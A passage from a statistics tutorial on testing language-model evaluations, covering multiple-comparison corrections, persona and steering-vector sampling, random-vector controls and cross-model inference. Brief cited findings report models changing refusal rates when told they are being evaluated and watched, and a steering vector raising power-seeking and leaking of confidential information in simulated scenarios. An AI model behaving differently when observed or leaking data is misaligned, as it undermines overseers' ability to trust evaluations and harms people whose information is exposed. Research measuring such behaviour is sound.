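1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with $0.05/m$, the next with $0.05/(m-1)$, the next with $0.05/(m-2)$, and so on.
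3. Stop at the first p-value above its threshold. All the p-values before it are significant.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the false discovery rate:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Give the $i$-th p-value the threshold $0.05 \times i/m$.
3. Find the largest p-value that does not exceed its threshold. It is significant, and so are all smaller ones, even those above their own thresholds.

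The table applies all three to eight invented p-values. Each column gives the thresholds, in bold where the result is significant.

| p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | **0.0063** | **0.0063** | **0.0063** |
| 0.007 | 0.0063 | **0.0071** | **0.0125** |
| 0.012 | 0.0063 | 0.0083 | **0.0188** |
| 0.027 | 0.0063 | 0.0100 | **0.0250** |
| 0.030 | 0.0063 | 0.0125 | **0.0313** |
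| 0.045 | 0.0063 | 0.0167 | 0.0375 |
| 0.400 | 0.0063 | 0.0250 | 0.0438 |
| 0.750 | 0.0063 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |

Six results are significant without correction, one with Bonferroni, two with Holm and five with Benjamini–Hochberg. The p-value of 0.027 is above its own Benjamini–Hochberg threshold but is still significant under that method, because the next higher p-value, 0.030, is below its threshold.

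### Dependence between tests

The Bonferroni correction works whether or not the tests are independent. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never greater than the sum of their probabilities, so $m$ tests at $0.05/m$ have at most a 5% chance of producing any false positive.

Holm's procedure gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni. Suppose $m_0$ of the tests concern effects that don't exist. Before its first false positive, the procedure can have declared at most $m - m_0$ results significant, so the threshold at that point is at most $0.05/m_0$. The chance that any of the $m_0$ p-values falls that low is at most 5%. Holm's procedure always yields at least as many significant results as Bonferroni, so there is little reason to use Bonferroni, except that it is easier to explain and to turn into confidence intervals.

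The Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee is less general. It holds for independent tests and, as Benjamini and Yekutieli showed in 2001, for some kinds of positive dependence. For any other dependence, their correction divides every threshold by $1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/m$, which is 2.7 for eight tests and 4.3 for 40. With this correction, only the p-value of 0.001 in the table above would remain significant.

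The relevant dependence is between the errors in the slopes. In the example data set, the software samples the answers to each statement separately, so these errors are independent even if steering affects two similar statements in the same way. Tests become dependent when they share data, as when a researcher compares five personas with one baseline. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* points out that comparisons between conditions are strongly dependent when the conditions share the same items.

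Positive dependence makes false positives occur together. If all 40 tests always gave the same result, there would be a 5% chance of 40 false positives and a 95% chance of none, so the expected number would still be two.

Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, ran 2,000 simulations of four equally good models answering the same 400 questions. The six pairwise tests produced at least one false positive in 19.2% of simulations, which fell to 4.2% with Bonferroni correction. Six independent tests would have done so 26.5% of the time without correction. A better explanation for the gap between 19.2% and 26.5% than the one in the paper is that the pairs share models. If one model scores low by chance, all three comparisons that include it will show a difference. Mandujano Reyes links the gap to the correlation between the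 models' scores, but that correlation cancels when each pair is compared question by question.

Mandujano Reyes then compared six real models on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The best and worst models were only 5.3 percentage points apart. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction, and three did after either Bonferroni or Holm correction.

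A mixed model gave similar results only if it included a random intercept for each question. With intercepts only for the 14 subjects, the standard error of a difference was 0.0157 instead of 0.0130, because differences in difficulty between questions counted as noise. Even with the question intercepts, one of the three surviving pairs missed significance, with a p-value of 0.0034 against a threshold of 0.0033, so the ranking of that pair depends on which of two reasonable analyses is used.

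### Forty slopes and their average

In the example data set, the Bonferroni threshold is $0.05/40 = 0.00125$, so a slope must be at least about 3.2 standard errors from zero, or about 0.137 in size, to be significant. If the slopes are normally distributed, six or seven statements should have significant upward slopes and two or three should have significant downward slopes. Holm's procedure would rarely add more than one statement. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure would select about 15 statements, roughly ten with upward slopes and five with downward slopes, and on average fewer than one of these should be a false positive.

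Yet the average slope has a p-value of 0.09. These results are compatible because each single-statement test concerns only that statement, while the test of the average also accounts for uncertainty from the choice of statements. When some slopes are strongly positive and others strongly negative, a researcher can be confident about individual statements without knowing whether the average slope would be positive or negative in a new sample of statements.

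After a Bonferroni correction, the researcher can name the six or seven statements whose ratings steering raised, as well as those whose ratings it lowered. The chance that the list contains any false positive is at most 5%. The researcher can also say that the vector doesn't affect all statements alike. But the list isn't evidence that the vector makes the model more agreeable in general.

The Benjamini–Hochberg result covers a longer list but supports a weaker claim, that most of the 15 statements really moved. The 5% limit on the expected share of false positives applies to the whole list. If the researcher picks out only the ten statements that moved upwards, the expected share among those ten may be higher.

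None of the procedures corrects the size of the slopes. A statement with a true slope of 0.10 passes the Bonferroni threshold only when chance has exaggerated its slope, and in those cases the fitted slope averages 0.16. Researchers who want to know the size of a selected statement's slope should measure it again with fresh answers.

### What belongs in the family

Statisticians disagree about how to decide which tests to correct for. *Authors’ reply to ‘Multiple comparisons controversies are about context and costs’* (Sjölander and Vansteelandt, 2019) argues that methods based on error rates offer no way to tell relevant from irrelevant corrections, because any collection of tests seems as valid as any other. *Multiple comparisons controversies are about context and costs, not frequentism versus Bayesianism* (Greenland and Hofman, 2019) argues that the choice depends on the purpose of the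 study. In a study of many workplace chemicals, for example, the tests for age and sex should be left out of the correction, because nobody expects age and sex to have effects like those of the chemicals. Greenland and Hofman also think that the Bonferroni correction suits only studies in which real effects are rare and false positives do far more harm than missed effects.

A workable rule is to include in the family every test that could have produced the claim by itself. If the researcher would have claimed that steering changes the model's answers after finding a significant slope for any one of the 40 statements, all 40 tests belong in the family. A test of a single hypothesis chosen in advance does not need correction just because the same paper contains other tests. *Inconsistent multiple testing corrections (2024)* goes further and calls it a fallacy to use family-based error rates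 for conclusions about individual hypotheses.

The same rule applies to traits. If a researcher tests all five traits of a Big Five inventory and will report whichever one changes, the family has five tests. If the vector is supposed to affect agreeableness, the test for agreeableness can be its own family, and the other four form a separate family of tests for side effects.

With several models, the family of tests to correct for depends on the claim. Claiming that the vector works in at least one of six models requires a correction for six tests, but claiming that it works in all six requires no correction if all six tests are significant. If the vector does not work in all six, at least one model does not respond, and the test for that model has only a 5% chance of being significant.

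Fitting one slope per statement across all the steering coefficients keeps the number of tests equal to the number of statements. For 40 statements, this takes 40 tests, whereas comparing each of the six nonzero coefficients with the unsteered model would take 240.

Published studies differ in which tests they correct together. *Can Dialects Be Steered Like Languages? (2026)*, which steers models towards Arabic dialects, applies Holm's procedure to 120 tests at once, covering eight combinations of model and dialect, three pairs of conditions and five rating scales. After correction, steering with vectors still differed significantly from no steering in 31 of 40 tests. *MoE--LoRA Methods for Multilingual Adaptation (2026)* corrects for all 28 pairs of eight systems, although its table shows only the seven comparisons with the base model. This is stricter than necessary for seven planned comparisons,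 but the number of tests corrected for doesn't depend on which systems score best.

The choice of which tests to correct for can decide whether a borderline result is significant. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits (2026)* reports 40 contrasts, of which 28 were planned. A Gemini model's improvement on beam problems is significant after correcting for the 28 planned contrasts, but not after correcting for all 40. Reporting both results, as this paper does, lets readers judge for themselves.

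When it is unclear how many tests to correct for, using the larger number is often feasible because the threshold rises slowly. Going from 40 tests to 400 raises the Bonferroni threshold from 3.2 standard errors to 3.8, and the slope required in the example data set from about 0.137 to 0.16.

### Choosing the best layer or prompt

Layers and prompts cause the most trouble because researchers often try several and report one. Suppose a researcher tests steering vectors at 20 layers and none has any effect. At each layer, a Bonferroni correction for 40 statements keeps the chance of a false positive just below 5%. The researcher then reports the layer with the most significant slope. If the results at different layers are independent, the probability that this slope passes the threshold is

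$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{0.05}{40}\right)^{800} = 0.63.$$

The paper would truthfully describe a correction for 40 tests, but the researcher ran 800. Testing the average slope instead doesn't avoid the problem. The largest average slope among the layers would be significantly positive about 40% of the time. Neighbouring layers usually give similar results, so the actual false-positive rates would be lower, but they would fall to the intended level only if all layers gave the same result. Choosing among 20 wordings of the prompt has the same effect.

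One remedy is to correct for all 800 tests, which in the example data set would require a slope of about 0.17. Another is to choose the layer using separate data. New answers to the same statements are enough for a claim about those statements. A claim about agreeableness in general requires choosing the layer with one set of statements and testing it with another, because the layer that works best for the first 40 may do so because of their particular wording.

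A sign-flip test can also correct for the choice of layer. The researcher draws a random sign for each statement, multiplies that statement's slopes at all 20 layers by it, and records the largest absolute t-statistic across layers. After thousands of repetitions, the p-value is the share of these maxima that are at least as large as the maximum from the original data. Flipping a statement's slopes together preserves the correlation between layers, so this test is less strict than Bonferroni when the layers give similar results.

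Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, show how much freedom such choices can give. They replicated 37 tasks in which language models label texts for social scientists, such as identifying the political stance of a speech, and used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. By choosing among 18 models and a few prompt paraphrases, a researcher could have obtained a significant result for 94.4% of the hypotheses with no true effect. This figure applies to text labelling, not steering, and shows what a determined researcher could do rather than what researchers typically do. Some false results also come from systematic mislabelling rather than chance, so they will recur on new texts, and no correction for the number of tests will remove them. Baumann and colleagues recommend that researchers register their choice of model and prompt in advance and report every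 combination they tested.

### Partial pooling instead of correction

Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009), in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, reject the premise of these corrections. They argue that hardly any effect in social science is exactly zero, so there is little point in focusing on false positives in the strict sense. In their view, the errors that matter are getting the direction of an effect wrong and exaggerating its size. Corrections such as Bonferroni widen the confidence intervals but don't change the estimates. Gelman and colleagues instead fit a mixed model with Bayesian methods, which shrinks each estimate towards the average (partial pooling).

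If the true effects have standard deviation $\tau$ and each estimate has standard error $\sigma$, partial pooling changes the test statistic for the difference between two effects from $z$ to

$$z_{\text{pooled}} = \frac{z}{\sqrt{1 + \sigma^2/\tau^2}}.$$

The adjustment is therefore strong when the effects are similar and weak when they differ a lot. In the example data set, $\sigma$ is 0.042 and $\tau$ is 0.10, so the statistic shrinks by only 8%. The 95% intervals for single slopes would lie above zero for about 12 statements and below zero for five, nearly the same as with no correction. If the true slopes averaged zero with a standard deviation of 0.02, a fitted slope would have to reach 0.19 for its interval to exclude zero, which is stricter than Bonferroni.

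Gelman and colleagues simulated a study of coaching for a school test in eight schools. The true effects had a standard deviation of 5 points, and the estimates had standard errors of 9 to 18. Ordinary tests found at least one significant difference between schools in 47% of 1,000 simulations, and only 63% of the significant differences had the right sign. With partial pooling, 5% of simulations contained a significant difference, and 89% of the significant differences had the right sign. The 47% is not a family-wise error rate, because the schools' true effects all differed. Partial pooling can also miss real differences. When the simulated effects were twice as variable, it reduced the share of significant comparisons from 12% to 3%, although most of the 12% had been correct.

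The method assumes that the effects are exchangeable, meaning that the researcher has no reason in advance to expect one to be larger than another. This is plausible for 40 similar statements about agreeableness, but less so for a questionnaire that mixes five traits, or for one that mixes ordinary and reversed statements if steering also makes the language model more inclined to say "yes". The statistical model then needs a separate average for each group. The standard version also assumes normally distributed effects, so it would poorly describe a steering vector that strongly affects four statements and leaves the other 36 unchanged.

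Gelman and colleagues accept a conventional correction in one example, a study that found that very attractive parents have more daughters. They count 20 comparisons that the researcher could have made, so the p-value of 0.015 is above the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0025. The correction is reasonable here because real differences in sex ratios are tiny, so the assumption of no effect is approximately true. An evaluation in which most steering vectors do nothing would be similar.

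Partial pooling doesn't guarantee any particular family-wise error rate. Ogle, Peltier and colleagues (2019), in *Should we be concerned about multiple comparisons in hierarchical Bayesian models?*, tested partial pooling on 201,600 simulated data sets with 5, 10 or 20 groups, some of which had exactly equal means. When pooling was weak to moderate, even slightly unequal group sizes could push the error rate above the intended 5%. Questionnaires can produce unequal group sizes because models refuse some statements more often than others. Gelman and colleagues could reply that they never meant to control this rate, but researchers who want to publish a list of affected statements usually care about it.

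A reasonable compromise is to report the pooled slopes as estimates and use Holm's procedure to decide which statements to single out. Researchers who want to rely on partial pooling alone can simulate data like their own and check how often partial pooling produces false positives. Clinical trial regulators can similarly accept Bayesian adjustments if the plan is fixed in advance and its error rates are adequate, according to *Using Bayesian statistics in confirmatory clinical trials in the regulatory setting*.

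### Large effects and small clauses

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, report that correction made almost no difference to their results. They asked models to answer survey questions as people with given demographic characteristics, and measured how much of the variation in answers each characteristic explained. Models greatly exaggerated these relationships. Political views explain about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% in the models' answers. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the exaggeration was significant for all 32 combinations of question and characteristic in the World Values Survey, both before and after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction. (The main table gives 31.) For an American survey, it was significant for 10 of 12 combinations both before and after correction.

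Benjamini–Hochberg could hardly have changed these counts, although Chen and colleagues attribute their stability to the size of the effects, which are certainly large. If all 32 p-values are below 0.05, the procedure keeps all of them, because the threshold for the largest is 0.05. With 10 of 12 significant, it could remove a result only if some p-values were close to 0.05. Holm's procedure would have been a stricter check.

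Correction matters more when effects are moderate. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (Huang and Lee, 2026) tested whether the layout of a prompt affects how well three models predict people's attitudes to vaccines. Agreement rose in 23 of 24 contrasts. Ten increases were significant without correction, seven with a correction for the false discovery rate and five with Bonferroni. The 23 increases are weaker evidence than 23 independent increases would be, because the contrasts reuse answers to the same six prompts.

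In *Verbalized vs Behavioral Eval-Awareness in Frontier and Frontier-Adjacent Reasoning Models*, Jonnalagadda (2026) found a detectable combined effect but no detectable parts, the reverse of the example data set. The study added a note to the system prompt with three claims: that this was an evaluation, that safety researchers would review the response, and that they would compare it with behaviour in deployment. The full note made Claude Opus 4.7 refuse 6.7 percentage points less often and Qwen3-235B 5.4 points more often. Four other models showed no significant change.

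Jonnalagadda then tested each claim separately in all six models. He applied Holm's procedure to one family of 12 tests and another of six, and none of the 18 effects was significant. Every confidence interval included zero even without the correction, so the correction wasn't the reason. An effect a third as large as the combined one was too small to detect with at most 297 prompts per model.

| Model | Effect of the full note | Sum of the three separate effects | Difference | 95% interval for the difference |
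|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −6.7 | −7.7 | 1.0 | −4.7 to 7.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 5.4 | 5.1 | 0.3 | −6.7 to 7.4 |

Jonnalagadda calls the results "additive-compatible" and stresses that they don't prove the effects are additive. This caution is especially appropriate for Qwen3. If the three claims had no effect separately and worked only in combination, the difference would be about 5.4 percentage points, well inside Qwen3's interval. For Claude it would be about −6.7 points, which is outside the interval, so there is some evidence that the separate claims contribute.

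The two combined effects were not part of either family, because Jonnalagadda had planned them as a replication of earlier results for these two models. In a family of all six models, the effect on Claude (p = 0.001) would still be significant under Holm's procedure, but the effect on Qwen3 (p = 0.013) would not, because its threshold would be 0.01.

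## Personas, steering vectors and models as samples

Correcting for multiple tests does not help if every test uses the same persona text or the same steering vector. Suppose a researcher tells a model "You are a warm and considerate person", and its answers to 40 statements become more agreeable. The researcher wants to conclude that agreeable personas have this effect, but has tried only one description of an agreeable person. Another description, such as "You always put other people first", might have a larger effect or none. A steering vector is also one of many the researcher could have computed, because it depends on the training pairs and the layer. Results from one model may also not hold for others.

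Psychologists have the same problem when a single photograph or story represents a whole category. Their remedy is stimulus sampling, or using several instances of the category. Wells and Windschitl (1999), in *Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation*, consider it necessary whenever the instances may differ. As with statements, the need depends on the claim, so a developer who will deploy only one system prompt can treat that prompt as fixed.

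### Crossing personas with statements

In a crossed design, every persona wording appears with every statement. *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012) notes that psychologists seldom account for the sampling of stimuli, despite many warnings. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, give formulas for experiments with two samples, such as people and the faces they judge. The same reasoning applies to persona wordings and statements.

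Let $d_{wi}$ be the change from the baseline in the average answer to statement $i$ under wording $w$:

$$d_{wi} = \delta + u_w + v_i + r_{wi} + e_{wi}.$$

Here $\delta$ is the average effect of the persona, $u_w$ is how much more or less wording $w$ does than the average wording, and $v_i$ is the same for statement $i$. The term $r_{wi}$ is specific to one combination of wording and statement, and $e_{wi}$ is the scatter of the answers. With $p$ wordings, $q$ statements and $m$ answers per combination, the variance of the average effect is

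$$\text{Var}(\bar{d}) = \frac{\tau_W^2}{p} + \frac{\tau_S^2}{q} + \frac{\tau_{WS}^2}{pq} + \frac{2\sigma^2}{pqm},$$

where $\tau_W$, $\tau_S$ and $\tau_{WS}$ are the standard deviations of $u$, $v$ and $r$, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of single answers. (The 2 is there because the baseline is noisy as well. It assumes as many baseline answers as persona answers.)

Adding statements reduces every term except the first. Suppose the effect has a standard deviation of 0.10 points between wordings, 0.30 between statements and 0.20 between combinations. Suppose also that the researcher collects 20 answers per combination, and that these answers have a scatter of 0.5.

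| Wordings | Statements | Persona answers | Variance from wordings | Variance from statements | Other variance | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 1,600 | 0.00500 | 0.00225 | 0.00081 | 0.090 |
| 2 | 500 | 20,000 | 0.00500 | 0.00018 | 0.00007 | 0.072 |
| 10 | 100 | 20,000 | 0.00100 | 0.00090 | 0.00007 | 0.044 |
| 25 | 40 | 20,000 | 0.00040 | 0.00225 | 0.00007 | 0.052 |

Going from 40 statements to 500 takes more than twelve times as many answers but lowers the standard error only from 0.090 to 0.072. Even infinitely many statements would lower it only to 0.071. Ten wordings and 100 statements take 20,000 answers, the same number as the 500 statements, and give a standard error of 0.044.

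Having only two wordings is a bigger disadvantage than these standard errors show, because the researcher has to estimate the variation between wordings from a single difference. A t-test on the two wording averages has one degree of freedom and a threshold of 12.7, so an effect typically has to exceed 0.9 points to be significant. With ten wordings and 100 statements, and the approximation for degrees of freedom that Judd and colleagues recommend, about 0.09 points would be enough.

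A researcher who clusters by statement and ignores the wordings won't notice any of this. With two wordings and 500 statements, that analysis gives a standard error of 0.016, less than a quarter of the correct value. Even if agreeable personas had no effect on average, about two thirds of such studies would report a significant effect.

Researchers comparing a warm and a cold persona can reduce the error from wording by putting "warm" and "cold" into the same ten templates. Separate texts for each character would add error because they would also differ in length and style. With shared templates, the general effect of each template cancels, just as a statement's level cancels when the statement appears at every steering coefficient. The remaining error from wording comes from variation between templates in the difference between warm and cold.

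The argument also applies to replications. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* recommends using a new and often larger sample of stimuli, so that the result can't depend on quirks of the original ones. Rerunning the original persona text on the original statements mostly checks that the software works, and the result can still depend on those quirks.

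### How much the wording of a persona matters

In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) ran a large crossed experiment with personas that describe the user rather than a character for the model to play. They conveyed the user's gender, ethnicity or age through six cues. Two cues were names and two were explicit statements, placed either in the system prompt or in the user's message. The other two were earlier conversations written by real people or generated by a language model. Each cue had five versions per persona. Seven models answered 1,666 questions three times with every version, producing more than ten million responses.

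Comparisons between personas depended heavily on the cue. Out of 24 combinations of task and attribute, the researchers found significant differences between personas in only one when they put a name in the system prompt, in nine when they used real conversations, and in 20 when the user's message mentioned the attribute explicitly. On two tasks, the differences between Black and White users tended to go in opposite directions with real conversations and explicit mentions. Results correlated between 0.91 and 0.96 from one cue to another, but these correlations include differences between questions and data sets, which are similar under any cue.

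A researcher who used only one of these cues could have reported almost no bias or bias nearly everywhere, depending on the cue. Some of this spread reflects real differences between the cues, since an explicit statement gives a model more information than a name does. Ten paraphrases of one persona should therefore produce less spread.

The counts of significant results are uncertain because the tests treated every response as a separate observation. In the task about who is at fault in a personal dispute, each persona had about 52,500 responses but only five conversations, and Weeber and colleagues did not control the conversations' topics. A significant difference between two groups of users may therefore be a difference between two sets of five conversations. Averaging the responses within each conversation before testing would show whether it is, and the crossed design makes this easy.

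In *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, Tosato, Helbling and colleagues measured how much models' ratings change with the order and wording of questions. They gave personality questionnaires to 25 open-weight models in 250 random orders and, separately, with 100 paraphrases of each question. They set the temperature to 0 and usually kept earlier answers in the prompt. Even in models with more than 400 billion parameters, the standard deviation of ratings for the same question exceeded 0.3 on a five-point scale.

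If these deviations were independent, the average of 40 statements in a single run would have an error of $0.3/\sqrt{40} = 0.05$ points, more than half of the 0.09-point shift across the whole grid in the example data set. The actual error could be larger, since one order affects many answers at once. Fresh contexts remove the effect of order but not the effect of phrasing.

Tosato and colleagues also conclude that misaligned personas make answers more variable, but in the main results they report a significant increase for only one clinical persona, schizophrenia. They varied the wording and order of the questions but not the wording of the personas, so the finding comes from a single description of that persona and doesn't show that misaligned personas in general have this effect.

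### Shares of variance in annotations and surveys

Estimates of how much personas matter can vary widely within a single study. In *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, Hu and Collier (2024) calculated how well facts about people, such as their age, gender and attitudes, predict their answers. These facts explained between 0.5% and 10.6% of the variance in ten data sets where people had labelled texts for qualities such as toxicity, politeness or irony, but 71.9% for a survey question about the vote in the 2012 American presidential election.

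Both numbers describe human answers. They limit how much a simulation can gain from a persona, but they don't measure how strongly models react to one. The vote is also an extreme case, because it is a single question in a polarized country and the predictors included political attitudes and behaviour. Most survey questions presumably fall between the two. Hu and Collier found that persona prompts improved a model's predictions more on questions where facts about people better predicted their answers. The models were from 2023, so the size of the improvement may be out of date, but the pattern implies that a persona's effect depends on the statement. A study with few statements could therefore find that personas matter a great deal or hardly at all.

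Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues (2026) report in *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* that later results are still mixed. One of the few consistent findings in their review is that the choice of attributes matters. They cite a study in which irrelevant details, such as a name or a favourite colour, lowered performance on objective tasks by up to 30 percentage points. Two descriptions of the same kind of person can therefore have quite different effects because of details the researcher considers irrelevant.

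### Other ways to extract the same vector

For steering vectors, the extraction method takes the place of the wording. In an exploratory experiment in *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, Hsu, Chou and Chen (2026) steered an 8-billion-parameter Llama model along directions for psychological scales such as loneliness and empathy, and recorded how each direction changed the answers on every other scale. They then tested whether the pattern of changes resembled the correlations between the same scales in 272 Taiwanese students. Their p-value came from a Mantel test, which shuffles the scale labels many times and counts how often the resemblance is at least as strong as the one observed.

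The correlation was 0.28 (p = 0.009) with directions fitted by regression to the students' data. It was 0.14 (p = 0.216) with contrastive directions, computed as differences between average activations for high and low scores. A researcher who had tried only the regression method would have reported a clear success without seeing the weaker result.

These results also don't show that one method works and the other doesn't. The p-values imply standard errors of at least about 0.11 for both correlations, so a difference of 0.14 could easily be chance. The contrastive run also covered only nine source scales instead of 16. Hsu and colleagues add that the results in other models were sensitive to the layer and the extraction method. The p-value of 0.009 doesn't account for this uncertainty, because shuffling the labels doesn't change the directions.

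Researchers can easily get several vectors by computing each one from a different random subset of the training pairs. But if all the pairs come from one template, the vectors will be nearly identical, and counting them as separate treatments would be pseudoreplication. A new set of pairs for each vector, preferably written by different people or generated from different prompts, is a better sample of the ways to express the trait.

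### Random vectors as a null distribution

Even if a vector reliably changes the answers, the change may have nothing to do with the trait. Adding almost anything to a model's activations disturbs it. Researchers can check for this by steering with random vectors:

1. Draw many vectors at random and scale each to the length of the real one.
2. Add them at the same layer with the same coefficients, and put the same statements to the model.
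3. Calculate the average slope for each random vector, and rank the real slope among them, ignoring the signs.

The p-value comes from the same formula as in the sign-flip test, with random vectors in place of random signs. With $R$ random vectors, the p-value cannot be lower than $1/(1+R)$, so a researcher needs at least 19 random vectors to reach 0.05 and 99 to reach 0.01. The null hypothesis is that the real vector is no different from a random direction. This is a stricter test than comparing the real vector's effect with zero, because random vectors can have real effects.

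If random vectors moved individual statements in the example data set as much as the real vector does, but independently, the vectors' average slopes would have a standard deviation of 0.017. The observed slope of 0.03 would be 1.75 standard deviations from zero, the same as in the t-test across statements. If random vectors also push all statements in a common direction, such as towards "agree", their average slopes will be more spread out. The t-test can't account for this extra spread, because a push shared by all 40 statements doesn't make their slopes differ.

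### One random vector is too few

Researchers recently steered Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model, with a vector meant to represent automated grading. They computed it from 270 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair stated that a script would check the answer, and the other that a human would evaluate it. Steering towards automated grading made the model more violent in simulated scenarios and less agreeable. In the later discussion, a reader repeated some of the tests and also tested one random vector of the same length.

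| Measure | Grading vector | Random vector |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness (0–100), change from unsteered | −15 | +1 |
| Openness (0–100), change from unsteered | −16 | +3 |
| Power-seeking (0–100), change from unsteered | +14 | +5 |
| Leaking confidential information, at −0.3 and +0.3 | 34% and 92% | 94% and 48% |
| Letting a person die, at −0.3 and +0.3 | 14% and 84% | 54% and 36% |

The random vector moved none of the personality traits by more than 5 points, but it changed the rate of leaking by 46 percentage points. The grading vector changed that rate by 58 points in the opposite direction. At a strength of 0.1, each vector changed the rate by 16 points.

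The 46-point difference is unlikely to be sampling error. All the rates are multiples of 2%, which suggests 50 runs each. With that many runs, the standard error of the difference would be about 8 points. This random direction apparently affects leaking, but a different random direction might have had no effect or a larger one.

With one random vector, the p-value from ranking can't fall below 0.5. Assuming that the effects of random vectors are normally distributed around zero helps only a little, because their spread can't be estimated well from a single value. The p-value would then be about 0.43 for leaking. For letting a person die, it would be about 0.16, even though the grading vector changed that result by 70 points and the random vector by only 18.

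Comparing a vector with random ones also can't show whether it represents what its name says. The two kinds of prompt differed both in who graded the answer and in whether the grader rewarded correctness or general quality, so the grading vector could reflect either difference. Another participant proposed comparing it with vectors from arbitrary contrasts, such as "top shelf" and "bottom shelf". This may be a tougher test than random vectors, because vectors from such contrasts come from real text and probably lie along directions that the model uses.

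### Ten random vectors and two models

*Playing Devil's Advocate* (Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ready-made vectors for three critical roles, including a sceptic and a judge, reduced sycophancy in Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 3 32B. Across 150 questions, all three vectors significantly reduced sycophancy in both models, after Holm's correction and in each of three test samples. The study also used ten random vectors, with very different results for the two models.

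On Gemma, the random vectors hardly changed sycophancy, and the roles' effects were 2.5 to 3.8 standard deviations beyond the random average. On Qwen, the random vectors lowered sycophancy by 0.76 logits on average, with a standard deviation of 0.91, and the roles' effects were only 1.0 to 1.7 standard deviations beyond that average. A vector built to reduce sycophancy did no better by this measure. Kelkar and colleagues acknowledge that part of the effect on Qwen may be a reaction to any disturbance.

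The researchers did not test the roles against the random vectors. If random effects are normally distributed, a new vector has to lie at least $2.26 \times \sqrt{1 + 1/10} = 2.4$ standard deviations from the average of the ten random vectors to be significant at the 5% level. All three roles meet this threshold on Gemma, and none does on Qwen. The Gemma result is slightly too favourable, because the researchers chose each steering coefficient to put the vector as far as possible from the random average. They used separate questions to choose the coefficients, which guards against luck in the questions, but they presumably used the same ten random vectors.

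The tests across questions correctly show that these vectors reduced sycophancy on questions of this kind. But judging by the average and standard deviation above, about 80% of random vectors would also reduce it on Qwen.

Steering in both directions removes part of this problem, because a slope fitted to symmetric coefficients cancels any effect that is the same in both directions. On Qwen, for example, random vectors lowered sycophancy at a coefficient of 200 and also at −200, by 1.10 logits. General disruption like this affects the slope much less than it affects a comparison with the unsteered model.

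### Questionnaire shifts in control standard deviations

In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) steered four open-weight models towards and away from risk-taking, and measured the models' questionnaire answers and their choices in two gambling tasks. They also steered each model with eight random vectors at the same layers and strengths. They divided every effect by the standard deviation of the random vectors' effects, so an effect of 5 is five times that standard deviation.

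An effect counted only if it was more than 3.5 of these control standard deviations from the random average. The exact threshold in their figure, 3.499, is the 1% threshold of a t distribution with seven degrees of freedom, which suits eight random vectors. (Allowing for error in the random average would raise it to 3.7.)

They also treated the steering vector as a sample. They extracted vectors using nine methods from four families, with at least two methods per family, and clustered standard errors by extracted vector.

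| Source of the vector | Median effect on questionnaires | Median effect on behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of risk-taking people | 6.6 | 0.7 |
| Big Five profiles | 8.9 | 0.4 |
| The model's own choices in the tasks | 1.8 | 42.1 |

Vectors from the two kinds of description passed the threshold in 31 of 40 questionnaire tests and in none of 40 behavioural tests. The fourth family, vectors from instructions for the tasks, affected both questionnaire answers and behaviour. But their effect on behaviour fell to 32% of its original size after the researchers removed directions for superficial cues, such as choosing larger quantities. A study with only one kind of vector could have concluded that steering changes what models report about risk, what they do, or both, depending on which kind it used.

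Control standard deviations measure how unusual an effect is, not how large it is. If random vectors barely move a questionnaire, a shift of 0.05 points can be many control standard deviations, so the original units are still needed. Kocielnik and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated the analysis in log-odds. Eight random vectors also give only a rough estimate of the control standard deviation. The true value could plausibly be anywhere from two thirds of the estimate to twice the estimate, so an effect measured as 6 control standard deviations could really be anywhere from 3 to 9.

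### From one model to five

A study of one model supports claims only about that model, however many personas and statements it includes. To claim that an effect holds for a class of language models, a researcher has to treat the models studied as a sample from that class, and such samples are usually tiny.

If a share $s$ of similar models has an effect, the chance that all $n$ models in a study have it is $s^n$. When all $n$ do, the smallest share we can't rule out at the 5% level is $0.05^{1/n}$. The table also gives the threshold for a t-test across the models' average effects.

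| Models, all with the effect | Threshold for a t-test across models | Smallest share of similar models compatible with the result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | no test possible | 5% |
| 2 | 12.7 | 22% |
| 3 | 4.30 | 37% |
| 4 | 3.18 | 47% |
| 5 | 2.78 | 55% |

So even five successes out of five barely support the claim that most such models respond. The table is also optimistic because it assumes independent random draws. In the experiment by Weeber and colleagues, correlations between models ranged from 0.68 to 0.88 and were stronger within a family, especially for the two Qwen models. Two sizes of Qwen therefore provide less evidence than two independent models would. The correlations between models were also lower than those between cues, so the budget may be better spent on models from new families than on more paraphrases.

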